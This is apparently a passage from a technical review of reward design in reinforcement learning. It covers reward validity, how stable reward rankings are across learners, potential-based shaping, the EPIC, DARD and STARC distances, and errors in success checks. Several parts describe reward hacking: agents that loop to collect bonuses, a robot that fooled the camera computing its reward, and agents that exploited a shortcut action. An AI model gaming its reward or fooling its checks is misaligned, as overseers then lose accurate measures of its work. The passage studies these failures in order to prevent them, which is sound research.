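4. Repeat for all 12 layouts. A reward that is valid in every one encodes the task.

With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid. With them in opposite corners, only 14 were, so 53% of participants had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. A designer who tested only on adjacent-corner layouts would have missed most of these failures.

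The main cause was a habit of rating each state by how good it seems, without considering how rewards add up. Most participants (83%) described their reasoning this way. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. These are reasonable ratings of the states, but an agent that keeps drinking at the water collects 0.3 on nearly every step. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid that most participants used, the food is nine steps away, and the agent becomes thirsty before reaching it more than 60% of the time. Once thirsty, it loses a point on each step back to the water. A round trip therefore earns roughly nothing, so the optimal policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat.

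Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation, and noticing the problem didn't always prevent it. One participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still wrote a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function was invalid when food and water were in opposite corners.

Value iteration requires a list of all states and the probability of every transition. The six-by-six grid has only 144 states per layout, so the computation is easy. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds. Dividing each into ten levels gives $10^{14}$ combinations, before counting the position of the cube, and the exact probabilities of how the cube slips are unknown. Training an agent for a very long time could replace the exact solution, but if the result were bad, we couldn't tell whether the reward or the learner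 caused it.

In large environments, a designer can still check a few cases by hand. Knox and colleagues compared the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that crashes halfway to its destination. The crash had the higher return under seven of the nine published rewards for which they could estimate both. A designer can reject a reward that fails such a test, but passing doesn't show that the reward is valid.

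### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No later experiment repeats the full comparison across thousands of rewards and several learners, but several test parts of it. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, kept the learner fixed (PPO) and varied the seeds and tasks, which came from MiniGrid, a collection of small worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward combines bonuses for seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them and opening doors. Metoyer scored 240 candidates by their average success rate during training, with three runs on each of two tasks, then retrained the six finalists with ten new seeds per task.

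The three finalists that scored highest in the search took the bottom three places in the retest. Only 5 of the 15 pairs of finalists kept their order ($\tau$ = −0.33), although the learner and tasks were the same. Some reordering is normal because finalists tend to be close in quality, but this result shows how much can happen without a change of learner.

Metoyer then trained 20 agents on each of five rewards, on the two search tasks and on KeyCorridor, which played no part in the search. The table gives the average success rate over training:

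| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Winner of random search | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Winner of evolutionary search | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Task reward only | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two weakest rewards are the same in every column, but the order of the top three varies. The values of $\tau$ between columns are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, far higher than in the Hungry-Thirsty experiments, though five rewards are too few for a precise estimate. The hand-designed reward also had an advantage on KeyCorridor, where it counted only picking up keys and opening the locked door.

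A small change to the environment lowered the score much more. When Metoyer added an action that let the agent collect the reward's bonus without doing anything useful, the evolutionary winner's score on DoorKey fell from 0.83 to 0.14, lower than the task reward alone scored.

The evidence on whether the ranking holds when the algorithm changes is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) compares learners that choose the next change to try when improving a delivery route. For simple bandit learners, one of the two rewards worked at least as well as the other on both routing problems, but neither was consistently better for the deep learners. The choice of reward affected PPO less than DDQN. The paper's explanation is that DDQN picks actions directly from value estimates trained on the reward, while PPO uses its estimates only to guide the training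 of a separate policy.

By contrast, *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) reports the same order of three rewards under two algorithms for training language models, GRPO and DAPO. The gains over the untrained model were 0.07, 2.14 and 2.83 points with GRPO, and 0.80, 3.09 and 3.84 with DAPO. The orders were likely to agree because the two algorithms are closely related and each reward adds a term to the one before. Two random orders of three rewards would also match one time in six.

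For a language model, the learner includes the model that training starts from, and the choice of that model can matter more than the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics test by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. A designer who tested only on Qwen would have concluded that a random reward was nearly as good as a correct one.

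The reason is disputed. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test in its original training, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the learner's effect more cleanly. It trained two saved versions of the same OLMo-2 model on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the outcomes still differed. The environment also matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that the effect of random rewards depends on the range of prompts used in training.

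The later results support Booth and colleagues' claim that rankings can change with the learner or the environment, but not the stronger reading that rankings are usually unrelated. Clearly bad rewards tend to stay bad, and the order of the top-ranked rewards is the least reliable.

### Holding out learners, seeds and layouts

The usual protection against overfitting is to keep some test conditions out of the search. For the cube task, the designer could proceed as follows:

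1. Before the search, set aside a second algorithm from a different family, a group of random seeds, and some changes to the environment, such as a heavier cube or a higher table.
2. Run the search with the first algorithm only.
3. Keep the best few candidates, a few from the middle of the ranking, the success signal and the reference reward. Testing only the finalists would make $\tau$ low for the reason that affected Metoyer's retest.
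4. Retrain on all of these with the original learner and the reserved seeds, in two separate batches. The $\tau$ between the batches shows how much agreement the noise allows.
5. Change the algorithm, with settings tuned for it, and compute $\tau$ against the original learner. Then go back to the first algorithm and change the environment.
6. Report the winner's success rate in every condition, together with each $\tau$.

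Suppose the second algorithm gives success rates of 0.60 for A, 0.75 for B and zero for C. Two of the three pairs keep their order, so $\tau = (2-1)/3 \approx 0.33$. C is a bad reward for both learners, but A beats B only for the first. With three candidates, $\tau$ can take only four values, so it would be much more informative with eight or more candidates.

With eight rewards and five runs per reward in each batch, the two original batches and the two changed conditions take 160 training runs, twice as many as a search over 80 candidates. A designer who can't do that many runs could drop the middle candidates first, then the changed environment if the robot will only work at one table.

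*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses held-out environments to choose the reward. The agent trains on one set of conditions, the search selects shaping rewards by their return on validation levels, and the final test uses levels that appeared in neither stage. This favors rewards that carry over to new conditions, but the third set is necessary because levels used to choose a reward can't also provide independent evidence that it generalizes.

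Some designers don't need a reward that works for other learners. If a team will train one arm with one algorithm, it can reasonably use a reward that suits only that algorithm, just as it can tune the learning rate for that algorithm. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learner. Testing the reward on held-out learners becomes important when the team publishes it for others to use, compares algorithms with it, or expects to change its own algorithm later.

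## Comparing reward functions without training an agent

When an arm trained on candidate C never lifts the cube, the fault could lie in the reward or in the learner, and the success rate doesn't show which. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that judging a reward by the policy it trains can make a good reward look bad, if the learner fails to optimize it, or a bad reward look good, if its flaw doesn't show in the test environment. Suppose a user wants the cube on the shelf, or failing that on the table, but never on the floor. A reward that ranks the shelf first but the floor above the table still trains an arm that uses the shelf every time. The flaw appears only when something blocks the shelf and the arm drops the cube on the floor.

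The alternative is to compare the candidate directly with the success signal, treating both as reward functions. A reward distance measures how differently two reward functions rank policies. It is computed from the two functions and a sample of transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. The distance should be zero for two rewards that always favour the same behaviour, so it has to ignore changes to a reward that don't affect the best policy.

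### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added terms are harmless. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. The shaped reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

On each step, $R'$ equals $R$ plus the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. The theorem is that $R'$ and $R$ have the same optimal policies for any potentials and any environment dynamics.

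To see why, add up the extra terms over the first $T$ steps of an episode:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero as the episode gets longer, or is exactly zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the episode starts. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

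A time limit makes this slightly inexact. If the cube task stops after 400 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the leftover term is about 0.018 times the potential of the final state. Without discounting, the leftover term would equal the full potential, and an arm could increase its return by ending the episode in a high-potential state without completing the task.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term without this form changes the optimal policy for some environment and some original reward. In a particular environment, other changes to the reward may also leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all such changes for a given task.

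A three-state chain illustrates the theorem and what happens when its condition is not met. The agent starts in $s_0$ and moves to $s_1$, where it can either enter the goal, which ends the episode, or return to $s_0$. The discount is 0.9, the success signal gives 1 for entering the goal, and the potentials of $s_0$, $s_1$ and the goal are 0, 0.5 and 0. The reward in the last column gives the same 0.45 for each move into $s_1$ but omits the balancing deduction.

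| | Success signal | Shaped reward | Entry bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ to $s_1$ | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $s_1$ to goal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $s_1$ back to $s_0$ | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Return from finishing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Return from looping forever | 0 | 0 | 2.37 |

With the shaped reward, finishing earns $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, the same as with the success signal, because $s_0$ has zero potential. A loop earns nothing because the 0.5 penalty for leaving $s_1$, once discounted, cancels the 0.45 earned for entering it.

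With the entry bonus, the agent collects 0.45 every second step, which adds up to $0.45/(1-0.81) \approx 2.37$. Finishing earns only $0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35$, so the optimal policy never completes the task. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known shaping bugs to terms like this one, and the simulated cyclist that rode in circles had the same problem.

A bonus below about 0.21 would have kept finishing optimal in this chain. At a discount of 0.99, the limit drops to 0.02, because an agent that values the future more gains more from repeating the loop. A designer who uses potential-based shaping doesn't have to work out these limits.

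### EPIC: removing the shaping, then correlating

Gleave and colleagues built a distance on this theorem, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward into a standard form in which any shaping cancels out, a step known as canonicalization:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from a fixed distribution over states, and $A$ is an action drawn from a fixed distribution over actions. If a designer adds 5 to the potential of the current state $s$, the reward $R(s,a,s')$ drops by 5. The average reward for leaving $s$ also drops by 5, and the formula subtracts this average, so the two changes cancel. The term for leaving $s'$ removes the next state's potential in the same way, and the last term removes any constant added to every reward.

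The second step draws transitions from what Gleave and colleagues call a coverage distribution, and computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonicalized rewards. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling every reward does not change the distance.

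On a three-by-three grid, EPIC gives a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a dense one that is a shaped and rescaled version of it. It gives a distance of 0.27 between two rewards called Path and Cliff, which have the same optimal policy if the agent never slips. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy for Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid a square with a penalty of 4. Training an agent only on the version without slipping would have made the two rewards look equivalent.

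The calculation also takes little compute. A quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons between rewards in a simple task on a line. Gleave and colleagues estimate that training policies for the same comparisons would take over four hours.

### Which transitions the data contain

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts the result of training in PointMaze, where a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward with four rewards learned from data and with one called Mirage, which they designed to fool EPIC. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The coverage data came from a random policy, an expert policy or a mixture of the two.

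| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
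| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return whichever data were used, and this still held when the wall was moved and new agents were trained. But the Mirage reward had the smallest distance in the table under random data and under expert data, although agents trained on it did about as badly as any. Neither the random policy nor the expert policy goes near the misleading spot, but the mixture does because it gets past the wall and then wanders.

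A success rate has the same weakness, since it depends only on the situations that come up during testing. But a trained agent seeks high reward, so one trained on Mirage finds the misleading spot by itself. The spot affects a distance only if somebody has chosen data that include it.

### DARD and STARC: using the environment's dynamics

EPIC's canonicalization averages the reward over randomly drawn next states, including ones the agent could never reach in a single step. For the cube, it evaluates the candidate reward on transitions in which the arm jumps across the table in a twentieth of a second. A hand-written reward may return meaningless values for such transitions, and a learned one was never trained on anything like them.

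DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance; Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) draws next states from the environment's dynamics instead. In the formula above, $S'$ becomes a state that could follow $s$, and a new variable $S''$, a state that could follow $s'$, replaces it in the terms for the second step. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that the last term, $\gamma R(S',A,S'')$, still pairs states that may not follow each other, so rewards for impossible transitions can affect the result. They give an example with three states in a cycle, where two rewards agree on every possible transition but DARD assigns them a nonzero distance. Wulfe and colleagues also gave no regret bound for DARD.

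STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) starts from the result that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, by a positive scale factor, and by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. For example, if a grasp slips half the time whatever the arm does, a reward of 1 for a firm grip and 0 for a slip is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for the attempt. EPIC and DARD don't remove the third kind of difference.

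STARC is a family of distances, computed in three steps. The simplest version picks any fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random, and canonicalizes with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under $\pi$, and $S'$ is a next state that the environment produces. The result measures how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. Normalization then divides the canonicalized reward by its overall size, so that a reward in points and the same reward in hundredths of a point become identical. The last step measures the distance between the two normalized rewards, which is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

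Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards correlated with regret, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. A different size measure raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Because the rewards were random, the experiment did not test a success signal paired with the sort of candidate reward an engineer would write.

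Estimates are also much rougher in larger environments. For a simulated arm that reaches for a target, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is zero. They suspect that the calculation turns all noise into extra distance. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but the 0.90 does not reveal that the shaped copy is equivalent to the true reward.

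### From distance to regret

A distance is more useful if it limits how much worse the trained policy can be. Let $R_1$ be the success signal and $R_2$ a candidate, with optimal policies $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$, and let $J_1$ be the discounted return under $R_1$. Gleave and colleagues proved that

$$J_1(\pi_1^*) - J_1(\pi_2^*) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

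The left side is the regret from optimizing the candidate perfectly. $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ measures the size of the success signal's values. $K$ measures how poorly the data cover the two optimal policies. If one of them makes a transition with probability 0.5 at some step, and that transition is 1% of the data, $K$ has to be at least 50. If the data leave it out, the bound doesn't apply. EPIC's canonicalization doesn't involve the dynamics, so the bound also applies to environments that the designer has never tried, provided the data contain the transitions that the optimal policies make there.

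The bound is very loose for a task like the cube. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $16/(1-\gamma)$ is 1,600. If the best policy always succeeds at the same step, $K\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ is at least 1. The success signal's return can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out complete failure only when the distance is below about 0.0006. In PointMaze, training on rewards at distances of 0.03 to 0.1 produced good policies, which the bound could not have guaranteed.

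Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's bound also limits the wrong quantity. A loss of return should be judged against the gap in return between the best and worst policies. EPIC's bound depends instead on the size of the reward values, which can be huge even when that gap is small. In the chain, raising the potential of $s_1$ to 1,000 changes the two rewards on the way to the goal to 900 and −999, but finishing still earns 0.9 and looping still earns 0. The objection is weaker when $R_1$ is an unshaped success signal, although the gap can still be small if the cube is out of reach from most starting positions.

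STARC's guarantee uses the gap. If the candidate rates $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$ that is the same for all rewards in the environment. The two policies don't have to be optimal, so this also covers a learner that stops halfway. There is a matching lower bound with another constant $L$: for any two rewards, some pair of policies loses at least $L$ times the gap times the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both properties equals theirs up to constant factors.

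EPIC has no such lower bound. Skalse and colleagues show that two rewards can rank all policies identically in every environment and still have a nonzero EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance could bound regret from below in every environment. For example, if the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, all policies earn the same and regret is zero under any reward. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment, so a designer who moves the arm to a higher table must recompute the distance.

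Both guarantees are hard to use because they concern worst cases and the designer usually doesn't know $K$ or $U$. In practice, the distances are more useful for ranking candidate reward functions than for predicting a success rate.

### Why a sparse success signal makes a poor reference

Suppose a designer measures how far each candidate reward in the chain is from the success signal. The candidates include the shaped reward, the entry bonus and the retreat penalty. The retreat penalty equals the success signal, except that it subtracts 10 when the agent goes back from $s_1$ to $s_0$. Its optimal policy is the correct one, to go straight to the goal.

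The table gives the EPIC distances for data that contain only the chain's three moves, in different proportions. The two moves that don't reach the goal are equally common. The canonicalization always draws states uniformly and counts a jump from $s_0$ straight to the goal as a success.

| Share of transitions that reach the goal | Shaped reward | Entry bonus | Retreat penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
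| One in 3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| One in 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| One in 1,000 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| None | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The distance between the same two rewards can be 0.14 or 0.64, depending only on how often the data contain a success. When successes are rare, the success signal is nearly constant, and most of the candidate reward's variation occurs where the signal doesn't vary. The correlation then falls towards zero and the distance rises towards 0.71 for every candidate that isn't exactly equivalent to the signal. When the data contain no successes, the signal is constant and its correlation with any candidate is undefined.

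For the cube, successful transitions will be rare. Random motion produces none, and even an expert that always finishes at step 100 produces only one in a hundred. If half the episodes come from that expert and half from a random policy that runs for the full 400 steps, the share is one in 500. The designer could include more successes, but the distance between the reward functions would then depend on how many the designer chose to include.

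The retreat penalty is also further from the success signal than the entry bonus in every row where the distance is defined, although the penalty leads to the correct behaviour and the bonus leads to endless looping. This ordering is consistent with what EPIC measures, which is whether two rewards agree in any environment. In an environment where the agent sometimes slips backwards, a penalty of 10 could make it avoid $s_1$ altogether. But a designer who has one table and one arm wants to know which behaviour each reward produces on that table.

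STARC gets this example right. With a random choice at $s_1$ as the fixed policy, the canonicalized success signal is 0.16 for entering the goal and −0.16 for going back. The retreat penalty gives 8.56 and −8.56, which become identical to the success signal's values after normalization, so its distance is zero. The entry bonus gives −0.18 and 0.18, so its distance is the maximum. Both distances are at the extremes because the chain has only one decision. In a larger environment, a dense reward can share the success signal's best policy but rank the other policies differently, and its STARC distance is then greater than zero. STARC still needs successes in the data, because without them the estimated success signal is zero everywhere and can't be used to distinguish the candidates.

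It may help to compare whole episodes instead of single transitions, because an expert that always succeeds has one success per episode however long the episode is. Gleave and colleagues tried this by correlating the two rewards' returns. The trouble is that shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state, which varies when the starting position does. In their simple task on a line, a sparse reward and its shaped equivalent came out 0.56 apart. (The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which a later section covers, also compares whole trajectories.)

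### Low error does not guarantee low regret

Many candidate reward functions are now learned from data, and the usual check on them is their average error on unseen examples. Fluri and colleagues proved that a low average error does not guarantee low regret. If the data distribution is fixed and covers every transition, a low enough error does keep regret low. But for any error threshold, however small, there are data distributions under which a reward function can meet the threshold and still have an optimal policy with high regret.

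The chain shows how this can happen. Suppose a learned reward matches the success signal on every move except going back from $s_1$ to $s_0$, where it gives 0.2 instead of 0. If that move makes up one in 1,000 of the examples, the average error is 0.0002. From $s_1$, looping forever has a return of $0.2/0.19 \approx 1.05$, while finishing has a return of 1. The optimal policy for the learned reward therefore never reaches the goal, and the regret is as large as it can be. An average error of 0.0001 would rule out the loop in this data set, but not in one where going back was ten times rarer.

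The mistake is rare in the data, but the trained agent makes the move every second step. Optimizing a reward changes which situations occur, and Skalse and colleagues give this same reason for not trusting accuracy on a test set.

The two PointMaze rewards learned from demonstrations came from a method that trains a policy and a reward together, and those policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. When Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, the returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were presumably reasonable along the paths that the original policies took, but a new policy starts out on different ones. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues study such relearning failures in small tabular worlds and continuous control tasks, and criticize earlier work for concentrating on the agent trained alongside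 the reward. Anyone who plans to reuse a learned reward should therefore train at least one fresh agent on it, however small its error or distance.

### Distances leave out learning speed

Two rewards at distance zero rank policies the same way, but a learner may find a good policy faster with one than with the other. The shaped reward in the chain is at distance zero from the success signal, and so is any potential-based reward that guides an arm to the cube. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, adding a small penalty to each hungry step left the ranking of policies unchanged but greatly improved Q-learning's performance.

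Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that receives the plain reward but starts with the potentials in its value table. Shaping thus gives the learner an initial guess at the values. A good guess speeds up learning and a bad one slows it, but with enough experience the learner reaches the same result either way. A reward distance removes this guess before comparing rewards, even though providing the guess is often the reason for writing a dense reward.

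Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tries to measure the missing part, under the name informativeness. The idea is that a reward is informative if an agent can see from the next few rewards alone which action is best. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following an optimal policy, counting only the immediate reward and the $h$ rewards after it. The $h$-step gap is

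$$\delta_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q_h(s,a)$$

which shows how much worse $a$ looks than the optimal action over that horizon. Let $\delta^*(s,a)$ be the true gap, computed from the original reward with no cut-off. One version of the criterion adds up the shortfalls over a chosen set of horizons, all states and all suboptimal actions:

$$I(R) = -\sum_{h}\sum_{s}\sum_{a}\max\big(0,\;\delta^*(s,a) - \delta_h(s,a)\big)$$

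The best possible score is zero.

Suppose the agent in the chain can also wait in $s_0$. Waiting once delays the goal by a step and lowers the return from 0.9 to 0.81, so the true gap is 0.09. Under the success signal, moving and waiting both give zero immediate reward, so the gap at $h = 0$ is zero and the score is −0.09. Under the shaped reward, moving gives 0.45 and waiting gives zero, so there is no shortfall and the score is zero. The criterion therefore gives different scores to two rewards that EPIC and STARC treat as identical.

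Devidze proves that shaping with the optimal value function, which gives each state the best return achievable from it, gets a perfect score at every horizon. The best action in every state then has the highest immediate reward, so learning becomes trivial. But *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that this is circular, because anyone who knows the optimal value function has already solved the task. The criterion has the same limitation, since it needs an optimal policy and the true gaps. It suits a teacher who knows the optimal policy and wants to help a student find it, which is the setting Devidze considers.

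On a 49-cell grid with four rooms, Devidze gave a Q-learning agent a hand-made reward of 1 for good moves and −1 for bad ones at five chosen cells. The agent settled on a suboptimal policy. Devidze then redesigned the rewards at the same five cells to maximize informativeness while keeping the original optimal policy optimal, which removed the problem. In a second task, the agent had to fetch a key before going to the goal. The agent failed to learn from the original sparse reward but learned from the redesigned ones.

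What counts as informative also depends on what the learner can already do. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define a second criterion that includes the learner's current policy $\pi_L$. In its simplest form it is

$$I(R \mid \pi_L) = \mathbb{E}\Big[w(s)\,\pi_L(a\mid s)\,\big(A(s,a) - \bar{A}(s)\big)\big(R(s,a) - \bar{R}(s)\big)\Big]$$

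$A(s,a)$ is how good the action is under a near-optimal target policy, and $w(s)$ is how often that policy visits the state. Bars denote averages over the learner's current choices, and the expectation is over the states and actions it currently encounters. The score is high when actions that are better than the learner's average also give higher reward than its average. In the chain, when the learner moves or waits at random in $s_0$, the shaped reward contributes positively to the score there and the success signal contributes nothing. Once the learner has learned never to wait, neither reward contributes in that state, because it always takes the same action and nothing differs from its average.

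Devidze and colleagues used the criterion to update the reward during training, and agents learned faster than with a fixed reward, especially when they started with different bad habits. They tested this only in two small navigation tasks and warn that a changing reward could make learning unstable. The experiments show that rewards built to score well can speed up training, but they don't test whether the score would correctly rank a designer's existing candidate rewards. Ranking those still requires training runs.

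## When the success signal misleads

The ranking of candidates A and B depends on 0.80 and 0.65 being the right numbers to compare. They could be wrong for two reasons. The check may be wrong about whether the arm completed the task, as when a camera misreads the cube's height. Or it may detect completion correctly but leave out something the designer wants, such as keeping the cube intact. A better camera would fix the first problem, but the second requires a different definition of success.

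### When the check makes mistakes

In a simulator, a program can read the cube's exact position, so a check of height and time rarely goes wrong. On a real table, a camera or a person has to judge. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $m$ the share of real successes that the check misses, and $f$ the share of failures that it passes. The designer then observes

$$\text{observed score} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f = f + p(1-m-f)$$

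With 20% misses and 10% false passes, the scores change as follows:

| | True success rate | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect policy | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.555 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The gap between A and B shrinks from 0.15 to 0.105, but the order stays the same. The observed score rises with $p$ whenever $m + f$ is below 1, which is true of any check that passes successes more often than failures.

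Even when the errors are equal, telling A from B with the same confidence takes about two and a half times as many test episodes, because the gap is smaller and the scores are closer to 0.5, where they are noisiest. The errors also inflate A's regret, which appears to be 0.34 against an assumed perfect score of 1.00 when it is really 0.20. A designer who checks some episodes by hand can estimate $m$ and $f$ and recover the true rate as $(\text{observed} - f)/(1 - m - f)$.

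### Errors that differ between candidates

Apart from chance, a check of this kind reverses the ranking only if its error rates differ between candidates. For example, B's reward might train the arm to hold the cube near the camera, where the cube looks higher than it is. B would then rank above A if the check passed more than 40% of B's failures. A could also rank below B if A's gripper hid the cube so often that the check missed more than about a third of A's successes.

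Agents do exploit errors in the signals used to judge them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a robot that moved between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, which fooled the model that computed its reward. That robot was training on the faulty signal. An arm that trains on a candidate reward has no incentive to trigger the success check falsely, but it may do so by accident, and a search over many candidates will tend to select a reward that leads to such an accident.

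Suppose one candidate reward in 50 produces a policy that never holds the cube properly but passes the check 90% of the time. If the error rates above apply to all other policies, a perfect policy scores 0.80 and would rank below this one. The chance that a search includes at least one such reward is 28% with 16 candidates and 80% with 80. Training new policies on the winning reward usually protects against a lucky score, but it doesn't help here because the new policies will pass the faulty check for the same reason the first one did.

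False passes are more dangerous than misses because a false pass can put a useless candidate at the top. A miss lowers the score of a good candidate, but another good candidate may take its place. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) find a similar asymmetry in training rewards. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, they argue that most of the examples in an earlier catalogue of reward hacking come from rewards that are too optimistic, meaning they give some behaviour more reward than it deserves.

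### Designs chosen with a cheap simulator

*Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) measured how much a designer of genetic circuits can lose by choosing among designs with a check that takes little compute. Genetic circuits are sets of biological gates that make a living cell compute a logical function. One program can verify that a circuit computes the right function, but it gives every valid choice of gates the same score. To rank the valid designs, an engineer needs a simulator, and one that takes little compute leaves out much of the biology.

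Flynn's measure is the regret from trusting the cheap simulator:

$$\text{fidelity regret} = \max_d s_{\text{ref}}(d) - s_{\text{ref}}(d_{\text{cheap}})$$

Here $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the score from a more detailed reference simulator, and $d_{\text{cheap}}$ is the design that the less detailed simulator ranks highest. Dividing by the range of reference scores makes the regret 0 for the best design and 1 for the worst. Because the space contained only 21,362 designs, Flynn could score all of them and calculate the regret exactly.

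Across 72 combinations of gate library, circuit and reference measure, regret averaged 0.369. It was at least 0.5 in 25 combinations and zero in only 6. A random choice among the valid designs would have an expected regret of about 0.54, so the low-compute simulator was useful but unreliable. How well it worked also depended on what the engineer cared about. For one yeast library, the average regret was 0.113 when the reference measured how clearly cells showed the circuit's output, and 0.801 when it measured how much the circuit slowed the cells' growth. The low-compute simulator doesn't model the load a circuit puts on a cell.

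When language models proposed designs and received a low-compute simulator's score as feedback, average regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. As a control, Flynn scored a single set of proposals against two references. With more searching, regret rose under the reference whose best design differed from the simulator's and fell under the one whose best design matched. The increase in regret therefore came from this mismatch, not from searching itself.

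These numbers don't give the error rate of a typical success signal, because the faster simulator gives graded scores rather than a pass or a fail. The gap also combines both faults, since some references measure a different property and others model the same property more accurately. The references are also simulators, built from laboratory measurements of single gates and never tested on whole circuits.

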